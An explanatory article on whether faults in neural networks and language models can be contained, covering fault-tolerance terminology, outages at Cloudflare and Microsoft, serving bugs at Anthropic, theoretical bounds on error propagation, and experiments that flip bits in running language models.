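# Can Faults in a Learned AI System Be Contained?

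## What it means to contain a fault in software and in a neural network

Fault containment means building a computer system so that a defect in one part does not make the other parts go wrong. It belongs to fault tolerance, the branch of engineering that tries to keep a system working while some of its components malfunction. Designers of telephone switches and spacecraft computers have practised containment for decades. The problem takes a less familiar form in large neural networks, the learned models behind chatbots and coding assistants, because training sets their contents and no engineer writes them line by line. A network may work well nearly all the time and still offer no way to keep a defect in one place. Judging how well a network contains faults requires the vocabulary of fault tolerance and a rough picture of how a language model computes.

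### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which are near-synonyms in ordinary English. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. It defines an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or suspected cause of an error.

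*Error Containment* (Hanmer, 2006) gives the example of an assembly robot. The control program stores the number of motor steps that turn the robot's arm by one degree, but a programmer has misplaced the decimal point. The wrong constant is the fault. When the program uses it, it computes a step count ten times too large, and that wrong number in memory is the error. The failure occurs when the arm moves. If it was meant to turn 30 degrees, it turns 300 and stops 60 degrees on the wrong side of its starting point.

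A fault doesn't always cause an error, and an error doesn't always cause a failure. The bad constant stays dormant until somebody orders a turn. If an operator cancels the order after the program has computed the step count, there has been an error but no failure. An error can also spread through a system without changing the output, because it is too small to matter or because something later cancels it out. This is called masking, and engineers often build it in deliberately.

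Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The arm's wrong turn is a failure of the arm and a fault in the assembly line that contains it. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, make the same point with a flat tyre. A driver who sees the flat has detected an error that a failed component caused. Fitting the spare in time for an appointment masks the error; otherwise the person waiting observes the failure of a larger system.

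### The four phases of fault tolerance

Relying on fault-free components instead of tolerating faults does not scale, as Saltzer and Kaashoek show with a simple calculation. If a system needs all *N* of its components, and each fails independently with probability *p*, the system works with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a thousand components that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, that probability is about 37%.

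Hanmer therefore divides the handling of a live fault into four phases. Detection establishes that something is wrong, containment stops the error from reaching other parts, recovery puts the system back into a correct state, and treatment removes the underlying fault, usually with a software update. For the robot, a check might reject any step count larger than a full turn (detection). The controller might then refuse to pass that count to the motor (containment) and return to its last good position (recovery), and a programmer would later correct the constant (treatment). Detection needs redundancy, meaning extra information to compare a value against. The robot's check works only because somebody knew in advance what a sensible step count looks like. Detection also has to be quick, because an error can spread while it goes undetected.

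Ordinary software confines errors mainly through its structure. Programmers divide a program into modules, each with an interface that specifies its inputs and outputs, so that other modules can check the values passed between them. Because an interface does not stop a buggy program from overwriting another program's data, operating systems run each program as a process with its own virtual memory. The process uses private addresses, which the hardware translates into physical ones using a table that has no entry for another process's private memory. A stray write then damages only the process that made it. Errors can still spread through messages and through actions based on earlier wrong results, so a receiving process has to check what arrives.

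Saltzer and Kaashoek list four ways a component with an internal error can behave at its interface. It can mask the error. It can report that its output is suspect, which engineers call fail-fast. It can stop, which they call fail-stop, and the rest of the system then needs a way to detect the stop, such as a timer. Or it can do nothing, in which case any of its outputs may be wrong. Reporting can be as simple as marking the data. For example, the usual standard for computer arithmetic includes a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which replaces the result of an illegal operation such as dividing zero by zero, and later steps can test for it.

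Recovery often means going back to a saved state, called a checkpoint, and running again from there. This often works because many errors don't recur. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the same bit is unlikely to flip on the second attempt. Avižienis and colleagues observe that many software bugs that survive testing depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which a restart usually changes. Restarting fails if the bug occurs every time or if the checkpoint already contains the error. Designers who need more protection run several copies of the system, preferably with different designs, and choose the output by vote.

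Masking an error can also hide the fault that caused it. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a memory chip with one bit stuck at zero, behind a code that can correct one wrong bit at a time. The module returns correct data, so nobody notices the fault. Then a cosmic ray flips another bit, the code can't correct both errors, and the module returns wrong data. They therefore want every module that masks an error to report it.

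### When separate machines fail together

None of this makes software containment reliable. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, whose network relays and filters traffic for many websites, could not deliver much of that traffic for about three hours. The affected services included X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes (2025).

Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions, made to improve isolation so that one user's bad query would not affect others. The change also made a second set of tables visible, and an old query that did not specify which set to read began to return duplicate rows. That query produced a configuration file listing the features, or traits of a web request, that a machine-learning model uses to score how likely the request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and copies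 it to every machine in its network. The traffic software reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the 200-feature limit, and the software crashed because its code did not handle that case.

In the vocabulary above, the careless query was the fault, which lay dormant until the permissions changed. The oversized file was the error, and the error pages that visitors saw were the failure. Each machine had its own memory and processes, but they all read the same file. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several copies fail together because of a shared cause, and isolating the copies from each other does not prevent it.

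Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The file crashed the new version, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. At first only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. This also slowed diagnosis, because it looked to the engineers like an attack. They ended the main outage by distributing an earlier, known good file and restarting the software.

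Attempts to recover from a failure can prolong it. On 12 November 2026, an outage hit Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services. Microsoft (2026) blamed a latent defect in its gateway servers that surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The faulty change had been running worldwide for more than three months, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). At the worst point, over 80% of servers in a key gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. Restarting the servers did not help at first. *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed each server that came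 back.

Conventional software sets a modest standard for judging neural networks. It confines many errors at boundaries that people drew in advance, but it confines errors poorly when they travel through something that all the parts share.

### How a language model computes

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers *x*₁ … *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function *f*:

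output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and the network reuses them for every input. Large models have billions of these values, and the largest have far more. The network computes its outputs, called activations, afresh for each input. A damaged weight can therefore affect every request until someone reloads the model, whereas a damaged activation affects only the request in progress.

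A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes that list through a stack of transformer blocks, often several dozen. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's list by itself. Neither part replaces the list. Each one computes a result and adds it on:

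*x* ← *x* + attention(*x*)

*x* ← *x* + feed-forward(*x*)

(Real models also rescale the numbers before each part uses them.) The list is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. By the end it holds the original token's numbers plus everything the blocks have added. A final step converts it into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

Conventional code then picks the next token. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the code draws at random from the most likely tokens, normally those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The code adds the chosen token to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next one. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. It may cause errors in the rest of the answer, or the model may correct it a sentence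 later.

Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token of some text, and a number called the loss measures how badly it did: the lower the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the higher the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

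*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually follow with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and with training that rewards good answers.

Nobody specifies what a particular weight should be or what a particular neuron is for. Saltzer and Kaashoek use "module" to mean a unit that fails independently of other such units, which is a stronger requirement than looking like a separate block in a diagram of the network. They add that the smallest subsystem around an error usually marks the limit of containment. If the network's blocks do not fail independently, that subsystem may be the entire network.

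### Where a fault can lie

Systems built on such a model can go wrong in four places, one of which is the hardware. A chip may multiply two numbers incorrectly, or a memory cell may change its contents, without any error signal. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It can produce wrong results even though the program and the original weights are correct.

When a model has learned the wrong behaviour, every chip works and every weight has exactly the value that training gave it, but the model still does something its developers did not want, perhaps because the examples contained mistakes or the reward favoured the wrong thing. The older definition of failure from Avižienis and colleagues is broad enough to cover this, since it includes cases where a system does not meet its specification and cases where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. But the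 fault may consist of small changes to a great many weights, with no single error to find, such as a misplaced decimal point. Restoring a saved copy helps only if the copy predates the bad training.

Bugs can also sit in the conventional code that trains a model or serves it to users. Anthropic found three overlapping bugs in such code in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. In the spring of 2026, a bug affected Claude Code, its programming assistant. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it kept deleting the reasoning at every turn, and users complained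 that the assistant was forgetful and repetitive. The bug did not affect the serving layer for the model itself. To users, all these bugs looked as though the model had got worse.

Finally, the model may be one faulty component of a larger system, in which other programs or models act on its output. When Cloudflare's old traffic software produced an incorrect score of zero, website owners' rules for blocking bots, which are ordinary code, worked as intended but turned away real visitors. The model's failure is a fault in the larger system, and whatever stands between the model and the rest of that system has to contain it.

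### Reach, harm, visibility and repair

People who say that a fault "spread" or "stayed local" may mean different things. Asking four questions about any fault helps, because the answers often differ from one another.

The measured reach of a fault depends on what one counts. Anthropic's misrouting bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Inside a neural network, counting altered activations, altered tokens or altered answers can likewise give three different figures for the same fault.

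A fault's reach is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Cloudflare's old software gave all its traffic the wrong score, but customers whose rules did not use the score saw no effect. An error confined to a single number can do more damage if that number is the dose of a drug.

A fault is harder to notice when it doesn't cause a crash. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. As with the stuck memory bit, tolerating errors protects users but also hides the fault from engineers. The deletion bug of 2026 got past human and automated code review, several layers of tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product, and it then took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

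Even in conventional code, it is uncertain whether a fault can be repaired without doing new damage. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers discovered that their software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. The fault occurred because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could give different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 the engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which had been masking a second bug. A fast approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether this bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before or after the routine, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers rolled the change back and switched to an exact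 routine, which was slightly less efficient.

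## The argument that a fault inside a neural network cannot be confined

In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) concluded that designers cannot apply error confinement to neural networks in its usual way, because a network's information is "holographically distributed". Each neuron or weight contributes a little to everything the network computes, much as each fragment of a hologram holds a faint version of the entire picture. An error in any of them therefore affects the whole computation, although it seldom destroys any part of it completely. Early researchers had often assumed that sharing the work among so many small units made neural networks naturally tolerant of faults.

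Piuri studied hardware faults in small networks that sort patterns into classes. To cover large models, and faults that come from training itself, the argument needs four premises:

1. Almost every internal value influences every output.
2. No part of the network does only one job.
3. No part has a stated correct output, so nobody can recognise a wrong value at the place where it arises.
4. Different behaviours share weights, so nobody can repair one of them alone.

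If all four hold, a network can dilute a fault but cannot confine it.

Influence alone would not rule out containment, because ordinary processes also influence one another and can check the messages they receive. But a check needs a standard of correctness, such as the robot arm's limit of one full turn, and nobody has one for a typical activation. Even without such a standard, engineers who somehow located a bad part could switch it off if nothing else depended on it, or correct it permanently if the correction did not change other behaviours. The argument needs the premises about jobs and shared weights to rule out these two options.

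Ablation studies provide evidence on whether a network's parts have separate jobs, and experiments with fine-tuning and model editing provide evidence on whether anyone can change one behaviour without changing others. The answers depend on what training happens to produce, as does whether internal values have recognisable correct ranges. The premise about influence is easier to examine because much of it follows from the network's arithmetic.

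### An error in a small network

Take a network whose last step turns two hidden values, *h*₁ and *h*₂, into scores for three possible answers:

score A = 0.6*h*₁ + 0.2*h*₂

score B = −0.2*h*₁ + *h*₂

score C = 0.1*h*₁ + 0.3*h*₂

For some input the correct hidden values are *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0.5. The scores are then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.25, and A wins. The table shows what happens if a fault changes only *h*₁.

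| *h*₁ | Score A | Score B | Score C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | A |
| 1 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.21 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A and B tie |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | B |

Any error in *h*₁, however small, changes all three scores, but the winner changes only when *h*₁ falls below 0.5. Raising *h*₁ never changes the winner, because it raises A's score more than the other two. Whether an error does harm therefore depends on its direction and on whether it is large enough to overcome the winner's initial lead.

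The threshold also depends on how the rest of the system uses the scores. A language model converts them into probabilities and draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. With the standard conversion, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, answer A has a 43% chance when *h*₁ is correct and a 37% chance when *h*₁ is 0.6. A program that always takes the top answer would behave the same in both cases, but one that samples would choose A less often when *h*₁ is 0.6, and nobody could detect the fault from a single answer.

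### Masking and graceful degradation are different from containment

If a program reads only the winning answer, the small network masks every error that leaves *h*₁ above 0.5. The error still reaches all the scores and narrows the margin between them. If *h*₁ drops to 0.7, for example, answer A still wins, 0.52 to 0.36. But B now catches up when *h*₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, whereas before the fault *h*₂ would have had to reach 1. The masked fault has made the network more vulnerable to the next one, much as a stuck memory bit uses up the protection of an error-correcting code.

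Graceful degradation describes average performance over many inputs as damage grows. Each input has its own margin, so a network tends to get the close calls wrong first and the clearer cases later, and its accuracy declines gradually instead of collapsing. An engineer who knows only how accuracy declines can't tell which answers are wrong. If a network retains 99% of its accuracy, its errors may be spread thinly across every subject, or it may have lost one small subject altogether.

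Containment would mean that a known part of the system stayed correct. In the example, a designer could remove *h*₁ from the formulas for B and C and obtain their correct values, 0.3 and 0.25, some other way. An error in *h*₁ would then affect only score A. The winner could still change if *h*₁ fell below one third, because the winner depends on all the scores. How far an error spreads doesn't determine whether it does harm. But unlike masking, containment lets the designer know which values to trust.

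### A limit on how far an error can grow

The example has only one step. In a deeper network an error passes through many layers, each of which may enlarge or shrink it. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a limit on the result. They treated the network as a set of small machines that fail independently. A failed neuron may crash, in which case its output counts as zero, or it may send an arbitrary wrong value. For a network with *L* layers and one output, they showed that the output can't change by more than

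*Fep* = the sum, over every layer *l* from 1 to *L*, of *C* · *f*ₗ · *K*^(*L*−*l*) · *P*ₗ · *v*

where *P*ₗ is the product of (*N*ₘ − *f*ₘ) · *w*ₘ over every later layer *m*, from *l* + 1 to *L*. (For the last layer there are no later layers, and the product is 1.) *Fep* stands for forward error propagation, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- *f*ₗ is the number of failed neurons in layer *l*.
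- *N*ₘ is the total number of neurons in layer *m*, so *N*ₘ − *f*ₘ of them still work.
- *w*ₘ is the largest weight, ignoring its sign, on any connection into layer *m*, and *v* is the largest weight on a connection into the output.
- *K* is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. It is the steepest slope of that function, so a change of size *d* going in can produce a change of at most *Kd* coming out.
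- *C* is the most that a failed neuron can transmit. (Strictly, the cap has to apply to the gap between the wrong value and the right one.) For crashes it equals the activation function's largest value.

The proof follows an error through the network one layer at a time. Each working neuron in the next layer receives the error multiplied by a weight of at most *w*ₘ, and its activation function multiplies the result by at most *K*. Since all *N*ₘ − *f*ₘ working neurons may pass the error on in the same direction, the layer multiplies it by at most *K* · (*N*ₘ − *f*ₘ) · *w*ₘ. The errors from failures that begin in different layers add up.

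The worst-case error grows from layer to layer if that multiplier is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For example, a network might have eleven layers of 100 neurons each, no weight larger than 0.1, and the standard sigmoid as its activation function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 whose steepest slope is 0.25. Each layer then multiplies the worst-case error by 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5. If one neuron crashes in the first layer, the ten later layers and the output weight limit the output error to 2.5¹⁰ × 0.1, or about 950. With weights of at most 0.01, the multiplier is 0.25 and the limit falls below one hundred-millionth.

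The network with the smaller weights looks almost perfectly safe, but it would be nearly useless because it would give almost the same output whatever its input. Its later layers shrink any change in a first-layer value, whether the change comes from an error or from a different input.

The theorem relies on assumptions that large language models don't fully meet. It requires an activation function with a maximum value and a limited slope, as well as the cap *C*. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui justified the cap by pointing to the limited capacity of biological synapses. They showed that without the cap, no network can tolerate even one neuron that sends arbitrary values, since a neuron in the last layer could send a number large enough to outweigh all the others. Many newer networks use functions with no maximum, such as ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.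 Computer arithmetic limits the size of a number, but the limit is often huge. Experiments that flip bits in running language models test how much this matters in practice.

A further assumption is that neurons fail independently, which suits chips in which every neuron has its own circuit. On an ordinary processor, one multiplier does part of the computation for many neurons. Piuri describes a digital design in which a single faulty link feeds wrong signals to every neuron in a layer and causes a massive failure. The formula would count that one physical fault as a whole layer of failed neurons.

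### What it takes to tolerate any single fault

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also used their limit to work out how many failures a network can tolerate. Suppose users can accept an output error of up to *ε* and the undamaged network has an error of at most *ε*′. The network then tolerates any failures for which *Fep* is no more than the difference, *ε* − *ε*′. A network with the minimum number of neurons for its task has no room for added error, so it can't tolerate a single crash. Real networks tolerate faults because they are over-provisioned, meaning they have more neurons than the task needs.

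For a network with one layer, the condition leads to a minimum amount of redundancy. To tolerate the crash of any one neuron, no output weight may exceed *ε* − *ε*′. Suppose the correct output is 1 for some input. The network must then reach at least 1 − *ε*′ there, and since a sigmoid neuron's value never exceeds 1, its *N* weights must add up to at least that much. Therefore

*N* ≥ (1 − *ε*′) / (*ε* − *ε*′)

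If the acceptable error is 0.10 and the network's own error is 0.05, the network needs at least 19 neurons, all with roughly equal weights. If its own error is 0.09, it needs at least 91. Tolerating a neuron that sends wrong values of size up to *C* multiplies the requirement by *C*, so the number grows without limit as *C* increases. These figures are minimums, because a network with equal weights may not be able to compute the intended function. Piuri was sceptical of an earlier scheme that divided a trained network's work among more neurons, arguing that it needed too many to build in hardware.

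The way a network divides its work matters as much as the number of neurons. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two extreme cases. One network outputs the average of *n* equal values, and the other copies a single value and ignores the rest. If each value has a small probability *p* of crashing to zero, both networks lose the same amount on average, but the variance of the loss is about *p*/*n* for the averaging network and about *p* for the copying one. With a thousand values, each crash reduces the averaging network's output by a thousandth. The copying network loses its entire output if the value it copies crashes, and is unaffected by a crash in any of the other 999. Spreading the work makes serious failures rarer by giving every fault some effect. This is the dilution in the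 argument's conclusion, and for random crashes it is often what an engineer would want.

### Why the limit is loose for deep networks

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their limit tight, meaning that some combination of weights, failures and input can reach it. It may still be far too high for a particular deep network, because the formula uses the largest weight and the steepest slope at every step and assumes that all the errors have the same sign. In practice, many weights are small, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and a neuron on a flat part of its activation curve hardly responds to changes in its input. In the eleven-layer example, the output is a sum of 100 terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and no failure could move it by more than 10, so the calculated limit of 950 is uninformative.

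El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, measured part of the gap. They generated random networks with four layers of four neurons, small enough to test every combination of crashes. With ReLU, making all the weights ten times larger multiplied the output error by 10⁴, as the formula predicts for four layers. Even when they removed the most damaging neurons each time, the error on the worst input was about a hundred times the error on an average input. They proposed a version of the formula that uses average weights to bound the expected error when neurons crash at random.

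Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible. El Mhamdi and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 48 neurons to read handwritten digits, and testing up to five crashes at a time on 60,000 images took about two months. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to remove 50 neurons from a network of 150. An efficient general method for finding the exact answer is also unlikely, because El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and their 2019 co-authors proved that even estimating the average error to a fixed precision is NP-hard, and no fast method is known for any NP-hard problem.

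The gap is even wider in language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the size of transformers' weight matrices during training so that they could calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the models' sensitivity to changes in the input. Such a bound also matters for faulty weights, because the layers after the fault receive its effect as a change in their own input. One 145-million-parameter transformer matched an unrestricted model's 39.4% accuracy at predicting text, but only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Sensitivity and activation size are different quantities, but activations this small suggest that the model operates far from its worst case.

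When Newhouse and colleagues forced the limit below 10, accuracy fell to 21.2%. One would expect such a drop if shrinking errors also shrinks useful signals. But in a small image classifier, they reduced the limit from about 7,600 to about 15 while keeping accuracy at roughly 45%, and the restricted network was also more robust to images deliberately altered to fool it.

The limit still depends on depth, despite better mathematics. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), the limit for a stack of layers is a product with one factor per layer, equal to (*BN*)^(*L*+1), where *B* is the largest weight and *N* the width. Attention is a further difficulty because no single constant limits its sensitivity for inputs of every size. According to the survey of earlier proofs in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), a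 limit exists only if the inputs have a maximum size. The rescaling step before each attention part helps to provide that maximum.

These results only modestly support the premise about influence. An error can reach every output of a deep network, and in the worst case it can grow at each layer. But a high worst-case limit doesn't show that typical errors grow, and the measured cases suggest that they do much less harm than the limit allows.

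### Retraining around a fault

Piuri ran simulations to test how typical errors affect small networks. The networks had three or five layers and learned to sort noisy patterns into six classes. The three-layer networks ranged from the smallest that could do the task to about twice that size. Piuri then added an error to a weight or to a neuron's output and measured how many patterns the network misclassified.

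A single wrong weight had very little effect, and even several at once often had little. A single faulty neuron caused substantial misclassification, even in networks with more neurons than they needed. A fault in the output layer was worst, because no later layer could compensate for it. In the five-layer networks, the extra layers magnified the effect of a fault near the input. These networks were tiny by present standards, and one neuron among a few dozen contributes a much larger share of the output than one among millions, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The results still show that having many connected units doesn't automatically make a network fault tolerant.

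Piuri then retrained the damaged networks with the fault still in place. This almost completely masked the wrong weights. After a neuron fault, retraining reduced misclassification, but Piuri considered what remained too large to neglect. Networks whose original training had stopped early recovered less well than fully trained ones.

Retraining may not fully compensate for a faulty neuron. Piuri begins with what he calls a simple form of error confinement, which sets all the weights leading out of the faulty neuron to zero. This stops the wrong value from spreading, but the neurons in the next layer also lose the correct value, and their other incoming weights have to make up for it. They can do so completely only if a weighted sum of the outputs of the other neurons in the faulty neuron's layer reproduces the lost contribution, using the same weights for every input. With *H* neurons in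 that layer, each receiving neuron has *H* − 1 weights to adjust and one equation to satisfy for each input pattern. Once there are more independent patterns than adjustable weights, an exact solution generally doesn't exist. Changes in later layers may still help, although Piuri found the equations for that case too complex to solve except in very simple networks.

Suppose *h*₁ fails in the three-score network and an engineer disconnects it. For an input with *h*₂ = 0.5, changing the weights on *h*₂ from 0.2, 1 and 0.3 to 1.4, 0.6 and 0.5 restores the original scores exactly. For another input, whose correct hidden values are *h*₁ = 0.5 and *h*₂ = 1, the undamaged network gives scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.35, so B wins. The repaired network gives 1.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so A wins. The repair thatworked for the first input causes an error on the second because *h*₂ was already carrying other information.

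Piuri's confinement step in effect makes the faulty neuron fail-stop, which requires knowing which neuron is faulty. In Piuri's simulations, the experimenter knew this because they had inserted the fault.

### Where influence stops

The premise is qualified with "almost every" because some faults have no effect on a given input. A ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is well below zero still outputs zero if an error moves that sum a little. A sigmoid neuron on a flat part of its curve behaves similarly. Piuri discusses training methods designed to push neurons onto those flat parts. These methods need longer training and more precise weights, and they make masking more likely but don't guarantee it.

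Errors in a transformer also spread in only one direction. Attention never uses later tokens, so an activation error at the fiftieth token can't change anything the model computed for the first forty-nine. An error that first appears in the output of the last block affects only the scores for the next token. If the code still picks the same token, the error disappears, because no later computation uses those scores. An error in an early block can spread much further. It enters the running sum and stays there unless a later block happens to cancel it, and attention can carry it to every later token.

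Designers can also build locality into a network. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci tested the Cerebellar Model Arithmetic Computer (CMAC), a design that engineers had used to control robot arms. A CMAC works somewhat like a lookup table. A fixed procedure called the address generator selects a small set of weights for each input, and the network adds them up to get its answer. Nearby inputs share many weights and distant inputs share none, apart from accidental overlaps that some versions allow to save memory. A damaged weight therefore affects answers in one region and leaves the others unchanged, so the fault is fully contained.

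Carter and colleagues trained networks with 250 weights to reproduce a wave, using 4, 8 or 16 weights per input. They then set the largest weights to zero one after another. The more weights the network used per input, the smaller the resulting error, because each lost weight had contributed less. In a separate test, they forced small weights to their maximum value. Using more weights per input then increased the error, because each oversized weight distorted the answers over a wider region.

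Local faults also created a measurement problem. The average error over all inputs stayed small, around a thousandth, even when a single fault had increased it tenfold. Carter and colleagues warned that such an average can hide a severe error in one small region, which could be disastrous for a machine under real-time control. They did not test faults in the address generator, although they expected those might be the most damaging. Every input depends on the generator, and an error there makes the network add up the wrong weights.

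## What one corrupted number does to a running language model

Researchers use fault injection to measure the usual effect of a fault rather than the worst case. They corrupt a value on purpose while a program runs and compare the result with an undamaged run. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per trial in three language models on thirteen tasks. Most flips did not harm the answer, but a minority ruined it. The outcome depended largely on where the bit was and when it flipped.

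### Accuracy after a single flipped bit

The three models were Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. They have between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Nine of the tasks were multiple-choice tests, and the other four required longer answers in mathematics or programming. Huang and colleagues flipped a bit either in an activation, to imitate an arithmetic error in the chip, or in a weight, to imitate damaged memory. They always took the model's most probable token, because random sampling would have made the runs differ even without a fault.

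Averaged over the three models, a flipped bit lowered accuracy by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks that required longer answers. These largest drops were on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5%, and on the programming test HumanEval, where it fell from 42.4% to 37.4%. Each trial had a single fault, so on average one fault made the models miss about one in twenty of the BoolQ questions they would otherwise have got right, though this doesn't mean that every damaged model became slightly worse at everything.

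Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found losses of a similar size in more than 13 million injections. Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the undamaged model. The largest fall was 13.09%, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems after two bits flipped in one weight. They flipped two bits in weights because memory in data-centre chips usually has an error-correcting code that repairs a single flip. They also compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and found no clear link between size and resilience. Neither team tested the largest commercial models, so the percentages may not carry over to them. The mechanisms, however, depend on arithmetic that all transformers share.

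Both teams changed numbers inside the model's layers. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked closer to the hardware and flipped bits in the instructions that a graphics chip was executing. On average across six small models, one flip caused a crash or changed at least one token in 21.7% of runs. Many of these runs crashed, mostly because the flip corrupted a memory address and ordinary memory protection stopped the program. For flips in the lower bits of a number, about 17% of runs crashed and fewer than 1% silently produced a different output. The old containment mechanisms therefore still catch many hardware faults in a language model, but they can't catch a wrong number in memory that the program is allowed to use.

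### Why the position of the bit matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in a form of scientific notation. In the 16-bit format float16, one bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent *E* and ten bits give a fraction *F*. For ordinary values, the number is

± 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

The number 0.5 has *E* = 14, or 01110 in binary, and *F* = 0. The first exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it raises *E* to 30 and changes the stored number to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit raises *F* to 1, which gives about 0.5005. The table compares float16 with bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits.

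| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in float16 | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 0.002 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 | about 0.5039 |

Only one of these flips produces a huge number. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2, which includes most weights, so flipping it usually makes the number grow. In float16, the flip multiplies a normal number below 1 by 65,536 and turns a number from 1 up to 2 into infinity or NaN. In a number of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number almost to zero. The network then loses one contribution, as it does when a neuron crashes. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari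 and colleagues had already found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits did more harm than flips from 1 to 0 in older image-recognition networks.

Language models show the same pattern. When Huang and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit in Phi's activations, its accuracy on BoolQ fell to 62.8%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%. Both Huang's and Sun's teams found float16 the most resilient number format, followed by float32 and then bfloat16. A flip can do more damage in bfloat16 than in float16 because bfloat16's longer exponent can represent far larger numbers, while float16 can't go beyond 65,504. Float32 has as many exponent bits as bfloat16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the highest one because float32 has twice as many bits in total.

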